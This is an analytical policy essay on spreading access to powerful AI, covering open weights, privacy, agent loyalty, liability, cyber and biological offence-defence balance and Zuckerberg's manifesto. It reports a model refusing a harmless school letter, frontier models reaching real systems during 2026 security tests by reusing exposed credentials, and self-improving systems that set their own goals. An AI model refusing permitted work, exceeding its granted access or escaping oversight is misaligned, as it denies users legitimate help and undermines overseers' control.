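Open weights offer the most secure access, but only to people with a machine that can run them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes about 1,000 gigabytes, while a good laptop might have 32 gigabytes of working memory.

*Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, distinguishes models that are available from models that are accessible. Far more people use a language model through a text box than run one themselves. Fordham Law's *Prof. Chinmayi Sharma Argues Open-Weight AI Models Aren’t the Solution* summarises a similar view, that open weights do less to democratise AI than their supporters claim. Open weights still benefit people who never download a model, because other companies can host it and compete with the original developer.

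Most people will depend on an affordable hosted service. Frazier (2026) warns in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* that justice and self-government could go to whoever has the largest AI budget, and wants Congress to intervene. Frazier's main example is the courts, where landlords hire lawyers and tenants usually don't. Having a lawyer lowers an immigrant's chance of deportation by 35 percentage points, so a model that did even part of a lawyer's work could make a large difference.

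In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that falling prices alone won't close this gap. If a tenant spends $20 a month on AI and the landlord's law firm spends $20,000 a month, cutting the price to a tenth gives each ten times as much, but the firm still has a thousand times as much as the tenant. That ratio probably overstates the tenant's disadvantage, because a model that reads the lease carefully once may find the mistake that wins the case, and further readings add little.

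A government could supply a model itself or pay for people to use private ones. Buying a $20-a-month plan for 100 million people would cost $24 billion a year. A public model would help people turned away by every company, but officials might read users' questions or decide the model's values. Public computing centres pose less risk of either if they let universities, libraries and small developers choose which models to run.

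Another option is common carriage, a duty to serve everyone who asks on fair and equal terms. American law has imposed such duties on railways, telegraphs, grain elevators and blacksmiths. Sitaraman (2026) explains in *AI as a Public Utility* that courts and lawmakers never had a fixed checklist for deciding which businesses should carry these duties. Most provided a service that many other activities depended on, and competition among them worked badly, either because a few firms could efficiently serve the whole market or because customers found it hard to switch. A hospital that has built one company's model into its software also finds it hard to switch.

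Goodman would start with compute. Her argument draws on *Technologies of Freedom*, in which the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool hoped that electronic publishing would spread power widely if governments didn't centralise control. Pool also saw that people's freedom to use a network might require rules for its owners. If Amazon had to rent chips to Anthropic's competitors on the same terms as to Anthropic, a new developer would have a better chance of competing.

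Utility regulation can also protect the companies it regulates from competition. Sitaraman lists preventing "destructive competition" among its traditional goals, and the American airline board kept newcomers out. A law can require equal treatment without giving a regulator the power to decide who may enter the market, and an AI law would be safer without that power.

Regulation may also determine who benefits from today's spending on data centres. Legal Theory Blog's *Chen & Kshirsagar on Who Will Benefit from GenAI Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces an abstract by two Princeton researchers who studied earlier infrastructure booms. They found that societies captured the gains when the assets outlasted their builders and regulation stopped a few owners from taking the profits that others made by using them. Railway tracks stayed useful for decades after the companies that laid them went bankrupt,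 but AI chips go out of date within several years, so the public probably can't count on inheriting much beyond buildings and power lines.

### Privacy from the provider and the state

People aren't very free to use a model if someone may punish them for what they ask it. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) imagines a dissident who needs a model's help to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her plan, a government can demand it, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal it. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, nobody else sees it. She also doesn't need a credit card from a trusted bank, a requirement that Gladstein says excludes billions of people.

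Gladstein trains activists for the Human Rights Foundation. Activists have used AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet is down. This is good evidence that AI helps them, but weaker evidence that they can manage with models they run themselves. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the personal agents that activists need. Police can also seize activists' laptops, and secret police can download the same weights.

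Gladstein's claim that open weights are a dissident's only safe option may be too strong. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026, promises a private mode in which not even Meta can see a user's information or give anyone access to it. Zuckerberg compares this to encryption on WhatsApp, but a hosted model is harder to make private because it has to process the text to answer it, whereas WhatsApp's servers only pass on encrypted messages. Meta would need hardware that hides the data being processed from its own staff, and a dissident whose life could depend on that privacy would want independent experts to check the hardware first.

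### A model that serves its user

A private model may still serve someone else's interests. Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, contrasts an airline's AI pricing algorithm, which adjusts fares to make customers spend as much as possible, with a loyal AI agent that compares dates and airlines to find its user a cheaper ticket.

Websites can stop a loyal agent from serving its user by blocking its access. According to Boulos, Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and Salesforce changed its terms to stop the search company Glean from using data held in Slack. Boulos doubts that antitrust law can fix this, because the practice is common across the industry and doesn't depend on one monopolist. He proposes a legal right for people to reach their own data, and the systems they depend on, using any software they choose. Boulos works for Imbue, which makes tools for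 AI agents and would benefit from such a right. The proposal would also need an exception for abuse, since a shopping agent can look a lot like a program testing stolen passwords. Websites could use that exception as an excuse to keep blocking competitors.

Loyalty also means helping with lawful aims that a model's maker dislikes. Zuckerberg complains that one leading model refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. That refusal is much harder to defend than refusing to write attack code, because it protects nobody from injury. A reasonable standard is the one for lawyers, who keep their clients' secrets and argue for aims they don't share, but may not help a client commit fraud.

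A lawyer also may not take money from the other side. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it has a reason to let its agents steer people towards advertisers. A law on loyalty would have to forbid such steering, or at least make the company tell users about it.

### Punishing misuse and paying for harm

If people are allowed to have powerful tools, the law must deal with those who misuse them. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* argues that state laws already prohibit almost all harmful uses of AI, so lawmakers should target bad conduct rather than the tools. This is mostly right for fraud and harassment. But no criminal could pay for a $10 billion disaster, so victims would be compensated only if someone else were also liable.

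The developer is the obvious party to hold liable. In the earlier example, access to a model added $200 million a year in expected damage, or $2 for each of its 100 million users. A liable developer could buy insurance, raise its price by $2 a year, and have money to compensate victims. It would also have a reason to make the model safer, since that should lower the premium.

A developer that gives away its weights doesn't collect the $2, and it can't control what strangers do with their copies. Strict liability might therefore end open releases even if no law bans them. Liability would also make hosted services refuse more harmless requests, as Barthold warns. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by capping the liability of developers that meet published safety standards and paying the remaining claims from a taxpayer-supported fund.

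### Limits on those who hold the strongest models

Wide access does little to spread power if a company or a state secretly has far better AI. Zuckerberg says the "most dangerous scenario" is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves, but he doesn't propose a law against it.

Such a law could give a developer that begins using a new model internally a deadline, perhaps six months, to offer it to the public, possibly as a filtered service, or stop using it for anything except safety tests. Without the option to stop, the deadline could force a company to release a dangerous model. But a six-month deadline can still conflict with defence. The companies that got early use of Mythos, for example, might need longer than that to repair their software.

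Governments would be harder to limit because an intelligence agency could keep its best model secret, and its own government would have to enforce any rule against doing so. At a minimum, a legislature would need both inspectors with access to classified systems and the power to cut off the agency's funding.

### Zuckerberg's plan

Zuckerberg's August manifesto is the fullest plan for wide access that any AI company has published. It depends on the idea that people who all have superintelligence will keep each other in check, and it touches on every requirement above.

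| Requirement | What Zuckerberg offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Restrictions on individuals only "when truly required" | Who decides, and on what evidence |
| Means | Free versions for billions of people, an auction for extra compute, and some open models | A duty to keep offering them |
| Privacy | A mode that not even Meta can read | A way for outsiders to check it |
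| Loyalty | Agents that share the user's goals, within legal and safety limits | A rule for conflicts with advertisers |
| Accountability | Help for police in identifying misuse, and a board that approves safety criteria | Compensation for victims |
| Limits on controllers | Most compute to go to people's own goals | A limit on how far ahead internal models may get |

The auction is meant to direct compute to whatever people "collectively find most valuable", but it would measure value by what they can pay. If a hedge fund bids $50 for an hour of compute and a student in Nairobi can bid only $1, the fund gets the hour, even if the student needs it more. The free version would help, but Meta would decide how good it is.

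Zuckerberg also wants laboratories to give the US government "intermediate training checkpoints", copies of a model saved before training is complete. They would also lend technical staff to help officials find and repair flaws in critical systems before the public got the finished model. Unlike the June order, this would let the government protect hospitals without shutting anyone out. But it would deliberately give the state access before its citizens, and an agency that finds a flaw can exploit it instead of repairing it. Zuckerberg prefers close cooperation to a "rigid process and review timeline", and proposes no court oversight or public record of what agencies do with the checkpoints. On those points his plan resembles the secret August framework.

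Goodman objects that the plan leaves compute with a few firms, which would decide how to share it out. Zuckerberg accepts that compute will always be scarce, and says Meta and other large companies should build much more of it and commit most of it to people's own goals. These companies could change their minds later, and users would have no legal claim against them. Common carriage would at least make part of that commitment a legal duty.

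Even if the companies kept their word, a majority of the compute might not be enough. Zuckerberg writes that an AI system working to improve itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of power. Suppose laboratories use 10 of every 100 units of compute for such systems and leave 90 to the public. If only the laboratories' systems have the improvement, they have the equivalent of 10 × 100 = 1,000 units, about 11 times the public's 90. Zuckerberg sees the danger of one such system overtaking everyone else, and hopes several laboratories will reach this stage together. That might keep the laboratories from dominating each other, but it would protect the public only if the laboratories also had to share the improvements.

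Meta's board offers some protection against Zuckerberg. Its independent directors are to approve the criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. But Zuckerberg describes Meta as a founder-controlled company, so directors who obstruct him may not keep their seats for long.

### Where the requirements conflict

A duty to supply people with AI limits the supplier's freedom, including Anthropic's freedom to refuse the Department of War. Applying the duty only to compute would reduce this conflict, because developers could still set conditions for their own models. Supplying everyone would also take many data centres, so people living nearby may have to give up some control over their surroundings.

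Privacy conflicts with accountability more directly. Zuckerberg wants laboratories to help police identify people who misuse AI, but Meta can't report an extortionist whose conversations it can't read. A hospital that sued Meta after an attack might also be unable to prove that Meta's model had helped the attacker.

A private system can still refuse requests. A filter can run inside the same sealed system as the model and block a request for attack code without revealing who made it. The filter would miss some attackers, such as one who splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. Nobody could correct a false alarm unless the user chose to reveal the conversation.

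A reasonable compromise would make ordinary use private and keep Mill's register only for a short list of dangerous capabilities. A dissident could plan a protest without anyone reading the plan. A hospital security engineer who wanted attack code would have to leave the private mode and sign the register, but only for that work.

This compromise works only while the developer keeps the weights private. Anyone who downloads them can remove the filter and doesn't have to sign a register. Gladstein's dissident and the extortionist both have the most privacy when they run a downloaded model themselves. So before each new model's weights are published, someone has to decide whether everyone may have its most dangerous capabilities.

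## Whether wide access could be safe

Wide access to AI endangers people, but Zuckerberg argues that it also protects them. In the manifesto that Meta published in August, he says that people with competing interests keep each other in check, so the best protection against someone else's AI is to have your own. He thinks defenders would outnumber attackers because most people don't want to attack hospitals. He also expects the police and the armed forces to have more compute than criminals, and sometimes better models.

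### The lawyer, the business and the security expert

Zuckerberg supports this argument with three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has much better lawyers.

This is plausible, but mostly because of how courts work. A judge normally hears both sides before deciding, so a landlord can't win just by moving first. A tenant with an equally good lawyer has a real chance to answer every argument.

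Similarly, a single business with superintelligence would beat all its competitors, but Zuckerberg expects a more dynamic economy if every business had it. In business, customers decide which firms win, and the law stops a firm from destroying its rival's factory. A firm that falls behind usually has some time to copy what its rival did. But equal models would remove only one advantage among several, since they wouldn't give a new online shop Amazon's warehouses.

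Zuckerberg's remaining example is cybersecurity. If only one person had a superintelligent security expert, that person could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he argues, all systems would become safer than they are now, because people would find and repair their flaws. But no one makes an extortionist wait until a hospital is ready, so the hospital's model helps only if the hospital has already used it to find and repair flaws. Equal access can restore a balance only if both sides have a chance to act before an attack succeeds.

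### Finding flaws and repairing them

Political scientists use the term "offence-defence balance" for how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019) that when both sides invest more, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later.

A simple example shows how wide access to AI could affect software security. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders are equally likely to find each one, and defenders repair whatever they find. If that likelihood is 10%, attackers can expect to find 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 flaws that defenders missed. At 50% they can expect to find 25, at 90% 9 again, and at 99% about one. Giving everyone better AI models would therefore make the program less safe before making it safer. If attackers found 90% of the flaws and defenders found only 10%,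 attackers would have 81 to use, so it still matters that the two sides are equally capable. The example assumes that they search independently. If both used the same AI model, they would probably find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders.

Repairs take time, however. Suppose attackers need 10 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and a hospital needs 30 days to test and install the repair. The hospital would be exposed for 20 days. If AI made both sides ten times as fast, the exposure would fall to 2 days. If it made only the attackers ten times as fast, the exposure would rise to 29 days.

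Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his reasons. Attackers can easily tell when an attack has worked, and automated tools do well at tasks with a clear measure of success. Defenders often have no such measure. They also work on live systems, where a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack, so a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

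The FBI recommends that defenders automate basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating systems, and have staff review it afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). This is sensible when a mistake is easy to undo. A hospital can restore a password in minutes, but automatically disconnecting the computers in an intensive care unit could kill someone before anyone reviewed the decision.

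When attacks take little effort, attackers can also keep trying after many failures. If a hospital stops 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting in at least once. The hospital would have to stop 99.999% of attempts to reduce that chance to 1%.

Defenders can respond by sharing repairs. A company that fixes a flaw in widely used software protects every hospital that installs the update, so outnumbering attackers helps defenders in such cases. It helps much less with a forgotten password on one hospital's old server, because other defenders aren't looking for it.

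### Cyberattacks in 2026

Defenders made large gains in 2026. On 3 November Richard Horne, who runs the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. Horne credited AI with speeding up these fixes, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. At that point, experts had not seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

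Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of an attack, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. These attacks are fairly easy to detect, though later tools may be stealthier.

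The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This helps explain why attacks increased even though defenders fixed so many flaws, since fixing Linux doesn't protect a hospital that left a password where anyone could find it.

The rise was sharper in Japan, where companies reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate rose from about 10 to 52. The total since April was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year.

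Some of that jump may come from how Japan counts breaches, because one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies that each file a report. Nippon.com says only that many of the breaches "are thought to" involve AI. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests that AI helped foreign hackers by removing the language barrier that had helped protect Japanese companies. If so, a rule against AI hacking tools would have prevented only part of the rise, because it would have left translation tools available, and hardly anyone wants to restrict those.

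On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using autonomous AI tools against governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. It named no victims or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but gave no count and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

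The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes two campaigns by groups based in China or aligned with its government. One group targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine, fewer than 5% of them. In several attacks, the other group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. A hospital that takes 30 days to install software fixes could not keep up with attacks this fast.

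Both groups used ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing defences. Attackers adopted it within weeks of its release in July, and it disappeared from its host, GitHub, on 8 October. By late November, the count of exposed ARTEX control panels had reached 8,427. Some belong to researchers, but 90% of the total first appeared after the removal.

ARTEX is good evidence that withdrawing published software, like recalling published weights, does little good once people have copies. It is weaker evidence against open-weight models, because ARTEX is a tool for directing models, not a model. Attackers use closed services too. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, though a company that publishes its weights can't ban people who run their own copies. Nobody knows how many of the autumn's attacks would have happened if developers had kept every strong model's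 weights private.

The events of 2026 don't test Zuckerberg's plan either, because developers still kept their models' best hacking capabilities from most people. Restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing may have revealed some of the flaws that companies repaired. Wider access to today's strongest models could also have much larger effects than ARTEX did. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models recently solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, which contained no planted flaw.

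Supporters of wide access can reply that better security would help hospitals more than limiting access to models would. The NCSC's finding that nearly all the attacks were preventable supports this. But many organisations have tolerated weak security for years, and it seems optimistic to expect them all to fix it within months.

### Why biology is harder to defend

Giving everyone the same model wouldn't give attackers and defenders an equal chance if the attack were a new virus. A software company can send a fix to a million computers in a day, but nobody can protect a million people from a new virus that quickly. A model might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but trials and manufacturing would still take months. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised its first vaccine that December. If cases double every five days, one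 case becomes about a million in 100 days. A vaccine developed three times as fast as that one would still arrive too late to prevent this.

Attackers face physical obstacles too. Someone with instructions for making a pathogen still needs a laboratory, practical skill and DNA, which researchers usually order from specialised companies. Zuckerberg wants governments to focus on the production and distribution of dangerous materials, because he expects these to be easier to control than knowledge.

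One strong proposal is a law requiring every DNA company to check its customers and compare their orders with a list of dangerous sequences. This would hardly affect anyone who uses AI for translation or homework. The defence would be incomplete, because a careful attacker might split an order among several companies, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make DNA.

Zuckerberg also advises humility about the danger, noting that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it pays less than hacking. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. Waiting for such cases is reasonable for a poison, which harms only people exposed to it, but the first case of an engineered contagious disease could start a pandemic.

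### Dickens's objections

Michael Dickens, a blogger who wants to pause frontier AI development, considers wide access to artificial superintelligence (ASI) less bad than many other plans but still not a good one (*On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, 2026). Whoever builds ASI first would have to give it to everyone else, and might decide not to.

A gradual plan might avoid this problem. Everyone would first get a capable assistant that is not superintelligent. Developers would then build a slightly better model, too weak to defeat all the existing assistants combined, and give it to everyone before building the next. A developer that kept a new model for itself would risk a conflict it couldn't win against the rest of the world. Dickens gives this plan a 1% to 10% chance of working and doubts it would help if attacking is easier than defending.

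The plan fails if one improvement is too large. A developer with the hundredfold gain in efficiency that Zuckerberg imagines might well win the conflict. Dickens thinks that keeping improvements small would require a binding agreement between countries on AI development, monitoring of chips, and a way to shut down a rule-breaker's data centres. A safe version of wide access would therefore restrict developers severely, even if it left users free. Dickens argues that a treaty to pause development looks no harder to achieve than these measures.

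Dickens also objects that a liberal order protects only those inside it. Most sentient beings are animals, and wide access to superintelligent AI wouldn't extend to factory-farmed chickens. The same problem would arise for digital minds, meaning AI systems that can suffer, if any exist. Dickens is right that a balance of power can't protect chickens, because they have no power. But this is a weak reason to prefer restricted access, since a few companies with all the best AI might care no more about chickens than the public does. With wide access, animal advocates would at least have strong models, though so would the farmers they oppose.

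Another objection is that wide access increases dangerous competition. Superintelligent agents with different goals might fight wars, take revenge, or threaten others with torture to get their way and then carry out the threat. Five agents form 10 pairs that could come into conflict, while 1,000 agents form 499,500. The danger wouldn't grow nearly that fast, because most pairs would have no quarrel and most agents would be too weak to cause a catastrophe. But with fewer powerful agents, it is harder to resist one that turns out to be cruel. The objection is therefore more persuasive against giving everyone the means of mass killing than against giving everyone a capable assistant.

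### AI systems that no user controls

The balance-of-power argument assumes that each AI system works for somebody. Zuckerberg accepts that a self-improving system would set its own goals, and he doubts that anyone can rely on it to be benevolent. He thinks people could tolerate such a system as long as they controlled the large majority of the world's machine intelligence, and he wants laboratories to monitor it and change their approach if it behaves harmfully.

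He also defines alignment as making agents share their users' goals, and argues that if billions of people come to use and trust personal agents, developers will by definition have solved it. This doesn't follow, because an agent can book flights and answer email reliably for years without anyone learning what it would do if it had a chance to gain power. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

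If most personal agents run on copies of the same few models, they may share the same faults. Agents that all misbehave in the same situation can't protect their users from each other. Zuckerberg hopes for several leading laboratories whose models have different values, which would help. But developers train on much of the same text with similar methods, so their models could still fail in the same situations.

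### How much time a restriction buys

If cheap models eventually match the best ones, restricting access can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this is where current methods lead. They use a standard formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

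Here C is the amount of compute used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Each tenfold increase in C removes only about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. For both, better chips and methods multiply what a dollar buys by about 3.9 every year. Under their formula, the gap in loss between the two developers' models grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years.

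The evidence for this is mixed. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by the price of running them, cheap models were quickly catching up with the best on a standard test. When they compared models by size, the gap seemed constant or even growing. They are also unsure whether the formula applies to models trained on their own output or by trial and error. They add that a small difference in loss may decide who wins a contest. This could matter for hacking, where the open-weight model Kimi K3 still did much worse than the best closed models in July.

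The risk of misuse, though, depends less on how far a cheap model trails the best one than on whether it can do the dangerous task at all. Suppose a model that can help make a pathogen costs $100 million to train today. If that cost falls 3.9-fold a year, it will be about $1.7 million in three years and $110,000 in five. A rule that applies only above a fixed amount of compute would eventually miss such models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that governments may need to regulate data, algorithms or research breakthroughs instead. That could mean stopping scientists from publishing ideas, which would raise much stronger free-speech objections than a filter on attack code.

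They call the period in which a few organisations have a large lead a "governance window". Trusted organisations can use it to learn how to handle powerful models before everyone has them, but a small group can also use it to gain power.

The value of a delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a capability would cause $200 million of expected damage in its first year of wide access, and $50 million a year once defenders have had a year to prepare. Immediate release would cause $300 million of damage over three years. A one-year delay would reduce that to $100 million if defenders used the year to prepare, but only to $250 million if they didn't, because the first year after release would still cause $200 million of damage.

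If 100,000 people have lawful uses for the capability worth $500 a year each, the delay costs them $50 million. At that cost, the delay is clearly worthwhile if defenders use the time, and only breaks even if they don't. Withholding the whole model would cost its users far more, so such a delay should, if possible, cover only the dangerous capability.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a programme for using this time. In "My Techno-Optimism" (2023), he argued that people should choose which technologies to speed up, favouring those that make defence easier than attack. He called this "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralisation or democracy. He thinks freedom survives more easily where defence is easy, citing Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect it from invaders.

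Buterin favours cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines to defend against disease. To protect computers, he favours secure hardware and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers intended. Zuckerberg expects AI to make most of the world's code verifiably secure one day.

Defensive acceleration appeals to people who distrust access rules because some defences work without anyone deciding who may use a model. An air filter, for example, protects a hospital's patients and is of no use to attackers. But other defensive technologies, such as tools that find software flaws, help attackers as well as defenders, so they raise the question of access again. Markets will probably also provide too little defence. A building's owner pays for its air filters, but much of the benefit goes to people whom visitors would otherwise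 have infected, so governments would have to fund or require some of this work.

Defences may also not be ready if superintelligence arrives within several years, as Buterin accepted in "d/acc: One Year Later" (2025). He would start by making people who use AI liable for the harm they cause. If that proved too weak, he suggested creating a way to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from several international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so those bodies could not exempt a favoured company, but they could stop nearly all advanced AI at once.
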